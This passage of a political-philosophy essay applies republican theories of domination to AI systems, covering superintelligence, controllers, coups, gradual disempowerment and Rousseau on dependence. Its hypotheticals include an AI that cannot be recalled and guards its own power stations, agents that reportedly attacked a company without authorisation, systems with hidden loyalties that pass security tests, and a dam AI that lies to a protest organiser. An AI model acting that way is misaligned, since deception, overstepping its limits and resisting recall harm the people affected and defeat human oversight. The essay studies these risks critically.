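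Sparrow argues that people would be unfree under a superintelligence even if it were friendly, asked them what they wanted and carried out their decisions. Power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", which requires more than a willingness to listen. A government must justify itself in terms that its citizens accept, and they must be able to stop it if they are not convinced. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

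Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that people can contest a decision only if they can tell it is arbitrary. They may be unable to follow the reasoning of something far more intelligent than they are. An off switch would then be of limited use, because they wouldn't know when to press it. Rost thinks a permanent gap in ability calls for new political theory because better institutions would not be enough.

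Sparrow's premise that nobody could check a superintelligence comes from the people he is criticising, and he calls it an article of faith among them. He doesn't claim to know whether such a machine will ever exist. His argument is therefore conditional, and doesn't apply to a system that people can still stop. The claim that friendliness is no check on power is much more secure. It is Pettit's point about the kindly slave-owner, and it holds for weaker systems too.

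### A system that cannot want to harm anyone

Some researchers would like to build an AI that never wants to harm people and never wants to change its own motives. Sparrow admits that this idea pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He argues that such a machine could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would still be subject to its whims. People would remain free only if the machine were unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. Sparrow thinks it is unclear whether a machine limited in this way would still be an agent.

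An agent that would succeed in doing something if it wanted to may still lack the power to do it. Suppose a prison guard has such a horror of keys that he cannot even want to touch one. He would succeed in locking a cell if he wanted to, but a prisoner with no other guard could walk out whenever she liked. The guard fits the exception that Pettit makes for a deep-seated neurosis.

Other people who say they cannot do something are unlike the guard. When the Church told Martin Luther to withdraw his criticisms, he reportedly said he could do no other. List thinks Luther could have withdrawn them, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. A slave-owner who "cannot" whip anyone because it would mean abandoning his values still has the power to do it.

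Whether a benevolent AI has the power to harm people therefore depends on how its benevolence works. If the waterworks system recognised that it could cut off a family's drinking water but always rejected the idea because it valued the family's welfare, it would resemble Luther. Its choice would be entirely predictable, but List points out that predictable choices are still choices, as when his friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink. If its design made it unable to choose to cut off the water, the system would resemble the guard and would lack the power. Nobody would have a reason to flatter either system if its motives could not change. That would remove much of what makes having a master so bad, though Pettit would say that the family still depended on the system that resembles Luther.

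A system can lack one option and still be an agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, observes that most people cannot want to torture an innocent child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. The waterworks system would still have many ways of sharing out the water. Sparrow's doubt is more convincing if the limits rule out nearly everything the system might want, leaving it little to choose. But a system could have many choices and still be unable to harm anyone. Sparrow also doubts that people could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and this practical objection may well be right.

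Republicans also require more than a system that cannot want to harm people. The system might cut off the town's brewery because it believed people would be healthier without beer. Since nobody could overrule it, the brewer would be subject to its will, even if it meant well. Sparrow warns that fixing a machine's motives in place could make this worse, because its fixed idea of people's interests might differ from their own.

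To avoid dominating the town, the system would have to be unable to override the townspeople's decisions about their water, even for their own good. AI safety researchers have a related aim called corrigibility, which means that a system cooperates when people try to correct it, shut it down or change its goals. Rost notes that nobody yet knows whether a system capable enough to resist can be made corrigible. Even if it can, the town would be free only if the people able to correct the system answered to the town.

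### The same argument about God

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in the place of the superintelligence. If people shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate them, then it seems they shouldn't want God to exist either. Anyone who wants God to exist, believer or not, has to find a relevant difference or reject one of the premises. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a God always knows what is best and has no irrational impulse to do anything else. God's ability to intervene in the world is enough for the argument, even if God never uses it.

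God might differ from a friendly AI because God is perfectly good, whereas the AI is only well disposed towards people. Luck answers that God would still be acting on God's own view of what is good for people, and they would have no control over it. A believer could reply that God's goodness, unlike an AI's, cannot fail. But if this means that God is unable to wrong anyone, an AI that was also unable to wrong anyone would be no different in this respect.

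God and an AI might both consult people before doing anything that affected them, but nobody could remove either if it stopped listening. The best reply is that people can decide whether to build an AI but not whether there is a God. That is a good reason to put political effort into AI and none into God, but it doesn't answer Luck, who asks what people should want to exist.

Luck answers Sparrow's doubt about agency by comparing AI with God, who cannot want anything immoral or irrational. People do not usually deny on that ground that God is an agent. One could reply that God's limits come from God's own reason, while an AI's come from its designers. But this makes God more like Luther and the AI more like the guard, so God, rather than the AI, would keep the power to do harm.

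The last difference Luck considers concerns Pettit's test of whether people can look each other in the eye. Nobody could look either God or a superintelligence in the eye as an equal. A believer might say that the test is about fear, and that people have no reason to fear a perfectly good being. But they would have no reason to fear an AI either if they could be certain that it was perfectly good.

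Luck concludes that none of the four differences justifies treating God and a superintelligence differently, and he seems to be right. His comparison shows that someone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should also say that God dominates people, and some republicans may be willing to. It doesn't show that a friendly superintelligence would not dominate people. Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy every other civilisation in the galaxy. In one version, a superintelligence that cannot act against human interests lets this happen. In the other, the superintelligence is able to stop it and does. Luck prefers the second, although people have a master in it. He thinks they should want as much freedom as is compatible with a power that would interfere only when it was right to.

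The example shows that somebody ought to stop humanity from destroying other civilisations, but not that whoever does so must be beyond anyone's control. Courts stop people from attacking their neighbours and remain subject to checks. Luck also compares a superintelligence to parents, who he thinks should have some uncontrolled power over their children, but he acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not. In any case, he effectively concedes Sparrow's main claim, because he is defending domination by the right kind of agent, and he isn't confident that an AI would be of that kind. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should accept a superintelligence as their master.

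### Power that needs nobody's support

Sparrow and Luck both rely on Pettit's definition. Gädeke's theory is harder to apply to an AI, because it makes a dominator's power depend on other people's support. She sets aside deities or aliens that need no such support and that humans could not control, because she regards status, and therefore domination, as a social practice between humans. She thinks domination between humans without anyone else's support is imaginable at most on an island with two inhabitants.

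A superintelligence that ran its own power stations and factories would be like the alien. Its power would be robust, since neither a passer-by nor the police could stop it. But no norm would give it that power, and no peripheral agents would sustain it. If Gädeke's theory applies to such a machine at all, it seems to imply that the machine would dominate nobody, even if it could confine or kill everyone. This is hard to accept, since the machine's power would be more robust than any slave-owner's.

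In a state of nature, where there are no effective institutions, the forceful can do as they like with everybody else. Gädeke counts this as domination because people could end it by establishing institutions. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence would dominate people for as long as they could still create institutions to restrain it. If it became so strong that they no longer could, it would stop dominating them. Gädeke could avoid this odd result by saying that the machine's power is a social product because people built it. But then the machine would dominate people, while an alien that treated them in exactly the same way would not.

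Gädeke's theory is a much better fit for an AI that still needs people to obey it. Suppose the waterworks system can only issue work orders, and engineers turn the valves. The police arrest anyone who reopens one, and most of the town treats the system's decisions as final. The engineers, the police and the neighbours are peripheral agents. If their habits leave some families at the system's mercy with no standing to object, the system occupies much the same position as the husband in the sexist society. Gädeke would have good reason to say that the system dominates these families, though she would have to drop her theory's restriction to relations between humans. Unlike the alien's subjects, the families can hope that the engineers will refuse to turn the valves.

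### Power over people and power to do things

Bales asks why an AI would want people to obey it. He distinguishes power to do things from power over people, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. That argument is about power to do things, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while everyone else becomes healthier. So even if AI systems became very powerful, they would not necessarily have power over people.

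An AI could have two reasons to want power over people. It might need their labour, or it might want to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Bales points out that both reasons depend on how capable it is. A weak system could not control people, while a very strong one could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from them. He calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone" and is uncertain whether any system will be in it.

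Even a system within that range might do better by paying people than by forcing them. If it used force, people might try to shut it down, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Trade would avoid that risk and give people a reason to leave it running, although a wealthy system might use economic pressure to control them.

Bales uses "domination" for illegitimate power over people, and grants that sufficiently powerful AI systems would plausibly have such power even if they never used it. He concentrates on whether they would use it, because he thinks that is harder to judge. For Pettit, a superintelligence that had no use for people and left them alone would still dominate them, as a slave-owner who never gives an order still dominates his slaves. On this view, the Goldilocks zone is where an AI would have a motive to command people, but an AI outside it could dominate them too. The zone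 matters more for Gädeke's theory, because a system that needs human labour may also need human obedience, which people can withhold.

Bales mentions one possible exception. A group of AI systems might set up institutions that stopped any of its members from mistreating people. This would protect people from each system, but they would still be at the mercy of the group unless they had some control over the institutions.

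AI systems could also harm people without giving them orders. Bales calls it incapacitation when people lose the ability to build a decent life, and disenfranchisement when humanity loses its influence over the future of civilisation. Both are more likely if a system's goals have no limit in time or scale. A waterworks system that only has to get the town through August has little reason to interfere with the next valley. One that has to store as much water as possible forever might have reason to take every river within reach and stop people from drinking. It could also ruin farmers in a distant valley by taking their river, without knowing they existed. The farmers would be incapacitated, but on Pettit's account the system would not dominate them until it knew that it could harm them.

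### A scoring rule, a present-day agent and a superintelligence

Suppose the town replaces its AI system with a points formula. Each household gets two points for every child and one for every person over seventy, and a computer shuts off the hundred households with the fewest points. The town could also use one of today's language agents, or a superintelligence that nobody can check.

| | Points formula | Present-day agent | Unchecked superintelligence |
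|---|---|---|---|
| Has goals and representations | No | To some degree, on many theories | Yes, if it is an agent at all |
| Knows of its power over people | No | Sometimes | Very probably |
| Could choose otherwise | No | Within its task, on List's account | Yes, except where its design makes it unable to |
| Has power that nobody else controls | No | Not while someone can reliably stop it | Yes |

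The points formula doesn't dominate anyone because, like List's thermostat, it does nothing that has to be explained by beliefs or choices. *Digital Domination* (2025) treats algorithms, together with the corporations behind them, as having dominating power over users. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, attributes that power to the people who develop and deploy AI systems. This is more accurate for a formula, since a household that wants more points has to persuade whoever sets them.

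A present-day AI agent comes much closer to being able to dominate people. It can pursue a goal, track its circumstances and choose how to reach the goal, and it may know whom its actions will affect. It usually lacks independent power, because someone can withdraw its access to the valves. If the waterworks engineers all go home in the evening and cannot intervene before morning, it might have that power overnight. Pettit would presumably say that it dominates the town until they return, provided that it knows what it can do. Gädeke would call its power opportunistic, because it ends when an engineer returns.

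A superintelligence that nobody could check would dominate people on Pettit's definition, unless its design made it unable to interfere against their will. Neither definition requires a dominator to be more intelligent than the people it dominates. If the town had scrapped its manual valves and dismissed the engineers who understood the pipes, an ordinary agent could have the same power over it.

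## Controllers who hand power to an autonomous AI

When a town scraps its manual valves and dismisses the engineers who understood the pipes, somebody has decided to do it. The councillors may later say that the AI system now chooses whose water to cut off, and that nobody should blame them. Depending on what they can still do to the system, they may have kept their power over the households and added a second master, handed the households to a new master, or given up a power that nobody now holds.

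### The powers a controller can keep

A controller can set an AI system's goals, override its decisions, alter it or withdraw it, and can often prevent other people from doing the same. One person may have all these powers over a small program on her own computer, but in a public service different people or institutions usually hold them. A ministry might set a system's goals, while only the company that built it can retrain it and only a judge can reverse a particular decision.

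The power to override the system's decisions is the most personal, because a controller can use it on one household at a time. If a councillor can turn one family's water back on, that family has a reason to flatter her. If she can only set the system's goals, she can still favour large families over small ones, but only through a general instruction. Withdrawing the whole system is too drastic a response to one bad decision.

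A controller who can change a system may not get the result she wants. *Digital Domination* cites reporting that Facebook's attempts to limit inflammatory posts spread them further. But the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also rejected changes that might have limited such posts, because he feared they would hurt profits. He could not predict everything the algorithm would do, but unlike Facebook's users, he could decide which changes to try.

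The person who sets an AI system's goals may not be the one who can withdraw it. The same article describes how Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor. OpenAI tried to end the campaign by blocking his access. The company may have been right, but voters had no say in the decision.

Developers can also withhold an entire model, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). But they cannot always keep their agents within bounds. OpenAI (2026) concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its agents had probably attacked another company without authorisation. Withholding a model that nobody uses yet is also much easier than withdrawing one that hospitals and police forces rely on.

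The power to exclude others determines whether anything checks a controller's other powers. If a court can also override the water system, the council has to reckon with the court, but a council with the only password does not. Someone might have only the power to exclude, like a guard who doesn't know how to run the system but lets nobody near the switch. The households still depend on him, because he could step aside and let others reach it.

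### A ruler who hands over the police

A hypothetical ruler, whom no court or parliament can check, has 5,000 police officers who will arrest anyone she names. Over twenty years, she hands their work to an AI system, which begins as a tool and then becomes an agent. At first she can recall the agent whenever she likes, later she can do so only with great difficulty, and finally nobody can recall it.

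| | Tool | Freely recalled | Recalled at great cost | Beyond recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on arrests? | The ruler and her officers | The system | The system | The system |
| Can she free one prisoner? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can she change its goals or design? | Yes | Yes | Only after shutting it down | No |
| Can she withdraw it? | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes, but the country then has no police for a year | No |
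| Can she keep others from controlling it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody else can control it anyway |

As long as the system is a tool, it suggests which streets to patrol, and officers make every arrest. The ruler has arbitrary power over the citizens, and so do her officers wherever she leaves them discretion. The software has no such power, but it may help her find her opponents.

When the AI is an agent that the ruler can recall at will, it decides whom to arrest and sends out machines to do it. The ruler reads a report every evening and can free anyone on the list. Even if she goes for months without freeing or arresting anybody, she keeps all her power, just as a kindly slave-owner keeps his when he gives no orders.

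In fact, her power has grown. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains that human police limit a government's power. If it antagonises them too much, or harms too many of the people they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. Machines that obey the ruler do none of these things. The paper adds that such a force might detect and stop unrest before the unrest put any pressure on the government.

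The system may dominate the citizens as well. On Pettit's later formula, domination depends on whether the people subject to a power can control it, so the ruler's control of the system does not protect the citizens. A plantation owner could dismiss an overseer at any moment, yet the slaves had reason to fear them both. If the system has the knowledge and choice that domination requires, the citizens now have it as an overseer, though they no longer have the 5,000 human ones. The system would not dominate them if the ruler's instructions were so detailed that they left it nothing to decide.

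By the time recalling the system would be very disruptive, the ruler has dismissed her officers, and the courts and prisons depend on the system's records. The system accepts new instructions only after a complete shutdown, and training another police force would take a year. A mother who begs the ruler to free her son may be told truthfully that the ruler can't do it without leaving the country unpoliced. The system's decision is final unless the ruler cares enough about the matter to accept that result, as she might to save her own son or her throne. Citizens are therefore in the system's power from day to day, but they are also in the ruler's power in any matter for which she would shut it down.

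The harm that would follow if the ruler used her power over the system could grow slowly as more officers retire and more offices come to rely on the system. There need not be a particular day on which she loses that power. It shrinks because using it would have consequences such as riots or an invasion, not because she is reluctant to use it.

Once the ruler can no longer shut the system down, it guards its own power stations and would arrest anyone who tried, including her. If the system is the kind of agent that can dominate people, it dominates everyone in the country, including the ruler, and she dominates no one through it. This assumes that nobody else can stop it either. If her generals could stop it by acting together, they would hold the power she had lost.

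### The people behind the system

Many writers on AI and domination look for the dominator among the people who make or control the system. Maas describes a power relation between a system's "shapers", who develop and deploy it, and the people it affects. The shapers' decisions influence how the system behaves, which affects what these people can achieve, so these people depend on the shapers. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2024), Maas argues that making the system explain its decisions would not end this dependence. A dictator could tell his subjects exactly when and why he will interfere with them, but nothing would force him to serve their interests.

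Maas sometimes describes the system itself as the dominator, but calls this "short-hand", because nobody can separate what a system does from the people who build it, deploy it and interpret its results. For Maas, the dominators are innovators who release new technology before there are rules to restrain them. Maas cites a 2023 open letter, with more than 30,000 signatures, that asked for a pause in AI development, and identifies the dominators as the AI labs to whom it was addressed.

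The test is sensible, since people plead with those who can do something, but it may pick out too many parties. The letter also asked governments to impose a pause if the labs would not agree to one. If a government could restrain a lab and does not, it helps the lab keep its power, but that does not mean it decides what the lab releases.

Maas also claims that "potential successful innovators" dominate everyone in a digital society, including people whom no existing system affects, because they could be subject to the next one. For Pettit, however, the mere possibility that a powerful agent will appear is not yet domination. Maas borrows the term "systemic domination" from Gädeke, but the claim doesn't fit Gädeke's theory either, because Gädeke applies the term to norms that disempower some people relative to others. People who may one day be subject to a new system have good reason to want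 laws in place before it is built, but nobody can use it against them yet.

*Digital Domination* offers better evidence that controllers matter. Americans feared that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, could promote or hide content in ways that harmed them, and they could not hold it accountable. The article treats the forced sale of TikTok as a way to bring the algorithm within reach of American legislators. The same algorithm might go on choosing the same videos after the sale, so this remedy makes sense only if much of the power belonged to the owner.

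Buying a system from abroad can give its supplier power. Suppose a ruler buys her police system from a foreign company that can change whom the system arrests by sending out an update. Her citizens are then at the company's mercy, and she may be too. *Digital Domination* reports that Elon Musk's company X complied with Turkish leaders' demands to censor some posts before an election. Executives in another country made the decision, and Turkish users could control neither them nor the government.

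Maas proposes giving the people affected by an AI system legal power over those who shape it. The European Union's AI Act calls for providers to involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", which leaves the providers to judge when that is. Maas would instead require by law that an independent person or body take part in designing a system, advise on whom to consult, and check that the developers take account of what they hear. The people consulted could contest how the developers used their advice.

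These rules could work when the AI is the ruler's tool or an agent she can freely recall, if someone could make her obey them. They could not work for an agent that can no longer be recalled, because no living controller could carry out what the citizens wanted. People who hope to control a system through those who shape it have to act while the shapers can still change it.

### Giving up power for good

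A ruler who has made her system irrevocable can argue that she no longer dominates anyone, because she can no longer interfere with people at will. Unlike a master who promises to be gentle, she cannot go back on her word, because she no longer controls the police.

The ruler is right that she is no longer the citizens' master, but they may have another. Two slave-owners could both give up their power for good, one by freeing her slaves under a law that prevents her from ever reclaiming them, and the other by selling hers to a stranger who will never sell them back. Only the first owner's slaves would be free. Likewise, if the ruler's AI system is an agent, the citizens have a new master. If it isn't, Pettit would have to say that they have none, as with Blunt's automatons that enforce a dead legislator's apartheid.

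The argument also gives rulers a reason to lie. A ruler who announced that she could no longer control the police, but secretly kept a way to command them, would dominate the citizens as before. She could also blame the machine for every arrest. Citizens would need a way to verify that she had given up control, and a ruler whom no court can check is unlikely to provide one.

Even an honest ruler used arbitrary power when she locked the system, because she alone decided what it would treat as a crime and nobody could object. Suppose she told it to arrest anyone who insults her family, and thirty years later a student goes to prison for joking about her grandson. The ruler cannot release the student, but the student is there because of the ruler's will. Similarly, a kidnapper who locks somebody in a cellar and throws the key into a river cannot excuse himself by saying he can no longer let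 her out.

The kidnapper's case also suggests a limit to this reply. His prisoner no longer has any reason to please him, because he can do nothing more to her or for her. He has committed a terrible wrong that continues until someone breaks down the door, but he no longer has any power over her. Likewise, the student suffers the effects of an act of domination, but on Pettit's definition the ruler stopped dominating people when she lost control of the system.

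It is harder to say how long the ruler's choice still matters after her death. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about nineteen years. He concluded that no law should bind people for longer than that, because the earth belongs to the living. Jefferson was thinking of laws that a people had made for itself. The ruler's subjects had no say even at the beginning, so her terms never had any authority that could expire.

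Her choice can, however, come to explain less of what the system does. Her order about insults is specific enough to fully explain the student's arrest. But suppose she had only told the system to keep public order, and it had since changed what it counts as disorder many times, in response to events she never imagined. Knowing what she wanted would no longer tell the student how to stay out of prison. The student would have to work out what the system was aiming at, which makes it much more natural to call the system the student's master.

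It also matters whether anyone could change the terms. If the generals discover after the ruler dies how to reset the system, and leave it as it is, they have taken her place, because the student's imprisonment now depends on their will as well as hers. People can tolerate an old constitution they never voted for largely because they can amend it. A ruler who wants to stop dominating her subjects without imposing a last decree would therefore have to give them the power to alter the system, rather than lock everyone out, including herself.

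### A few controllers, or none

Two accounts from 2025 describe how whole countries might come under AI rule. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup normally needs many supporters to occupy the ministries and arrest the opposition. AI systems could do this work without having to be persuaded to take part.

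Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that pass their security tests, so that military robots, for example, would later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few senior people could keep the best systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons, until nobody could resist them.

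All three routes depend on the power to exclude others from control. An army of AI systems would be much less dangerous to a republic if the courts and the legislature could also override it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend rules against using AI to seize power, audits to find secret loyalties, and wider access to the most capable systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical services from several independent suppliers. Their report is a forecast about systems more capable than people at most kinds of work. If such a coup succeeded, autonomous systems would do nearly everything, but the dominators would be easy to identify. They would be the few people who could command the systems, since those people would hold arbitrary power over everyone else.

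Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people lose control without anyone seizing it. They argue that economies and states serve human needs largely because they depend on people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to them.

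Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was, and their own decisions would matter less and less. Taxing AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs might not restore people's influence, because the state supporting them would no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the worst case to the life of cattle on an industrial farm, with people living in systems they neither understood nor influenced.

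In this account, every manager can still override, retrain or switch off the AI system her company uses. She leaves it alone because checking its decisions would slow the company down, and a competitor that didn't check would take her customers. She is like the owner of the stool workshop who could not shorten the week. She is also like the ruler when recall has become very damaging, except that in her case the damage would come from rivals.

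On Pettit's definition, this future doesn't require anyone to dominate humanity. All the managers together could stop the process, but they are not a group agent and, unlike members of a latent team, they don't expect one another's help. Particular companies could still dominate their own workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues do not say that the overall process is domination. They ask how far institutions satisfy what people want and leave aside whether those institutions are just, and both questions differ from Pettit's.

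The process could still produce a dominator. Kulveit and colleagues think a state run by AI might come to pursue its own survival and treat people as threats to manage. If such a state were a group agent in List's sense, it could dominate its citizens even if no human held real power in it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while governments still needed human police and taxpayers, people would keep some of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. Governments could also limit how far companies delegate decisions to AI, as Parliament limited children's hours in the potteries when no single firm could do so alone. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states will do this reliably, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The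 tobacco industry did so for decades, though many governments eventually regulated it.

The gradual process can make a coup easier even if nobody is plotting one. A democratic government might replace its police officers with machines year by year to save money, while keeping all its courts and elections. But it would be dismissing the people who could have refused to take part in a coup. Anyone who later gained sole control of the machines would not need to persuade any officers.

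## Dependence on things and AI rule as a force of nature

People might come to see a police force of machines that nobody can withdraw as more like a harsh climate than a government. They would learn what it punished and plan around it, as they plan around winter. Neo-republicans deny that winter dominates anyone, so perhaps they should also deny that the machines do. The idea that people can depend on things without becoming unfree long predates neo-republicanism. Its best-known statement comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau.

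### Rousseau on things and people

In Book II of *Emile* (1762), his treatise on education, Rousseau distinguishes dependence on things from dependence on men. Dependence on things comes from nature, has no moral character, and does not harm freedom. Dependence on men comes from society, gives rise to every vice, and corrupts both master and slave.

A farmer who needs rain depends on a thing. She may have a terrible year, but she has no one to flatter or resent. If she needs a neighbour's permission to draw water, she depends on a person. She will study his moods, and he will come to expect it. Rousseau remarks that people bear the nature of things patiently, but not another person's ill will. A child will accept being told that there is no cake left, unless he suspects that it isn't true.

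Rousseau thought that masters lose their freedom too, because they can do nothing without the people who obey them. A king is subject to his ministers, and they are subject to their clerks and servants. Rousseau repeats a joke by the Athenian leader Themistocles, who said his small son governed Greece. The boy ruled his mother, she ruled Themistocles, he ruled the Athenians, and they ruled the Greeks. An AI that needed nobody's help would be the first ruler to escape this dependence.

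*Freedom, Dependence, and the General Will* (Neuhouser, 1993) distinguishes freedom from independence. People are independent if they don't need one another, and free if they do their own will rather than someone else's. Needing other people endangers freedom because those who need help may have to obey whoever can give it. Complete self-sufficiency would remove the danger, but Liberty Fund (2024) points out that the division of labour in commercial societies leaves individuals unable to provide for themselves. Rousseau therefore looks for a way for people to keep needing each other without having to obey each other.

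### Laws as rigid as nature's

His remedy is to replace the individual master with law. If no human power could ever break a nation's laws, he writes, dependence on men would become dependence on things. *The Social Contract*, published the same year, has a similar aim. Rousseau argues there that when each citizen gives himself to the whole community, this secures him against all personal dependence. That is why he thinks making someone obey the law can amount to forcing him to be free. He also wants no citizen to be rich enough to buy another, or poor enough to have to sell himself.

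Hayek, too, likened general rules to laws of nature, but Rousseau asks for more than rigid rules. The laws must express the general will, which all citizens share and which aims at their common good. Neuhouser argues that the general will secures freedom in two ways. It is a precondition of "objective" freedom, because it protects people from having to obey particular individuals. People can have this freedom whatever they think of the laws that protect them. The general will also embodies citizens' "subjective" freedom, because when they obey it they obey their own will.

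An AI system that enforced good laws without exception might provide objective freedom more reliably than any human state, because human officials can bend rules. It could not provide subjective freedom unless the citizens willed those laws. Scholars disagree about whether citizens would have to make the laws themselves. In *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, Hatch (2024) describes the general will as an ability that citizens can exercise only together, just as supreme court judges can decide cases only together. Rousseau wrote that power can be transferred but will cannot. Hatch takes him to mean that a representative who always chose what the people would have chosen would still not be exercising their will. The same would be true of an AI lawmaker, however accurately it predicted their votes. Neuhouser attaches less importance to direct participation, so his reading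 leaves more room for good laws that citizens endorse but did not write.

Rousseau came to doubt that any state could put law above men. In a 1767 letter to the Marquis de Mirabeau, he compared the problem to squaring the circle. If it had no solution, he wrote, he would go to the other extreme and make the ruler as absolute as possible, and he wished that such a despot could be God.

### A tutor who arranges the world

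Rousseau wants a child to depend only on things. The tutor should give no orders and let physical obstacles do the teaching. When he has to refuse something, the refusal should be like a wall of brass, which the child will test five or six times and then leave alone. But the tutor decides which obstacles the child meets.

Rousseau tells how he dealt with a spoilt boy who was in his care for a few weeks. When the boy threatened to go out alone, Rousseau let him, having planned the outing with the father's consent. Neighbours talked loudly about a naughty boy whose parents had thrown him out, and other children teased him. A friend of Rousseau's, whom the boy didn't know, followed him and brought him home ashamed. The boy never threatened to go out alone again. He must have thought he had learned how the world treats such children, but Rousseau had arranged much of what happened to him.

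Rousseau openly recommends this method. He advises tutors to let the pupil believe he is in charge while they keep control, because "there is no subjection so complete as that which preserves the forms of freedom". Iheoma (1997), in *Rousseau's Views on Teaching*, accordingly rejects the common view that Rousseau wanted teachers not to intervene, and thinks he was trying to balance freedom with the need for control. Wolff, in *Rousseaus Émile*, asks whether, for Rousseau, education has to promote freedom by force.

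By Pettit's definition, the boy depends on the tutor and not on things, because the tutor misrepresents the boy's options and can rearrange them whenever he likes. This is so even though the boy doesn't know it and feels no resentment. One can say in the tutor's defence that his pupil is a child and that his control is meant to end, but a government that treated adults this way would have no such excuse.

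Design alone, however, does not make people dependent on the designer. Suppose the tutor builds a high wall around the garden and then leaves the country for good. The boy must live with the wall as he would with a cliff. He can blame the tutor for it but, like the prisoner whose kidnapper threw away the key, he has no reason to please him. Now suppose the tutor stays and moves the wall a little every night, depending on where the boy tried to climb it. The boy might take this wall for a fixed part of the landscape too, but the tutor is deciding each day where the boy can go.

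People subject to a necessity that someone has designed therefore depend on the designer for as long as he can change it, and on a thing once he can't. AI adds another possibility, because the tutor may build a wall that decides for itself where to move. Even if he then leaves for good, the boy will not be depending on a mere thing.

### The case for comparing AI to a climate

Imagine an AI that governs a country. Nobody can resist or alter it, and everyone knows how it behaves. Its defenders could argue as follows.

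1. Living under another's power makes people unfree because they have to watch, please and fear a will that may turn against them.
2. Nobody needs to watch a system whose behaviour everyone already knows, and nobody can please it.
3. Since no person can direct the system, nobody can use it against anyone else.
4. So people have no more cause to flatter or resent the system than they would have in a hard climate.
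5. So the system limits what people can do, but does not make them unfree.

This argument relies on what daily life under the system would be like, not on the system being stupid or lacking goals. No citizen would have better connections to the system than any other, so all of them could look one another in the eye. The system would bear them no malice. No human power could break its laws, which is what Rousseau asked of laws in *Emile*.

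The second premise is the weakest, because a will can be predictable. If a tyrant burns every village that hides a rebel, the villagers know exactly what to do to stay safe, and they do it because he will burn their houses if they don't. Regular behaviour can also feel unpredictable. Rousseau notes that a child regards as caprice any will that he does not understand, and adults might feel the same about a system whose reasons they couldn't follow.

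### A flood and three dams

Whether an AI is like a climate depends on how it deals with people, which is easier to judge if it does the same harm in every case. In each of four imaginary valleys, heavy rain floods the same number of farms, and the farmers lose the same amount of their harvest.

The first valley has no dam, and the river floods. In the second, a dam operator decides which bank to flood when the reservoir can't hold all the water. The dam in the third valley has a gate that opens and floods the same fields whenever the reservoir reaches a certain mark. Engineers set the mark long ago, and nobody can now move it.

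In the fourth valley, an AI system that nobody can override runs the dam. Its goal is to keep a city downstream dry. It has learned that farmers block the road to the dam when they expect the dam to release water. So it promises dry land to the woman who usually organises the protests, then opens the gate at three in the morning without warning.

| | Flood | Operator | Fixed gate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
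| Did people create it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it respond to what farmers do? | Only physically | Yes | Only if they change the water level | Yes |
| Does it anticipate their plans? | No | It can | No | Yes |
| Can farmers' reasons change the outcome? | No | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Who or what could have spared these farms that day? | Nobody | The operator | Nobody | The system |

Human origin distinguishes the dams from the flood, but it doesn't distinguish the dams from one another. Farmers below any of the dams can ask why people built it there, and somebody may owe them compensation. People may also have partly caused the flood, if pollution has warmed the climate and made the rain heavier. The farmers would then have a complaint against the polluters, but the rain still wouldn't dominate them.

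Something can also respond to what people do without dominating them. A river that meets a new dyke on one bank rises higher against the other, and bacteria become resistant to drugs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes software that sets the workloads of warehouse and delivery workers and cuts their hours if they fall short of standards it generates. If such a standard rose whenever workers sped up, they could never get ahead of it. But a simple feedback formula could do this, and the workers' complaint would then be against the firm that kept using it.

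Unlike a river or a feedback formula, the AI at the dam works out what the farmers are about to do and acts first to prevent it. A river may rise at night, but not because the farmers are asleep. Once they learn when it tends to rise, they are safer, because the pattern doesn't change in response to what they have learned. If the farmers post a night watch, the AI can act at another hour or bribe the watchman.

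A system that has to outwit people cannot let them know everything it will do, so this AI cannot be as predictable as the climate argument requires. A stronger system might not need to surprise anyone. It could announce that it would flood the farm of anybody who blocked the road, and always do it, which would make it predictable in the same way as the tyrant who burns villages.

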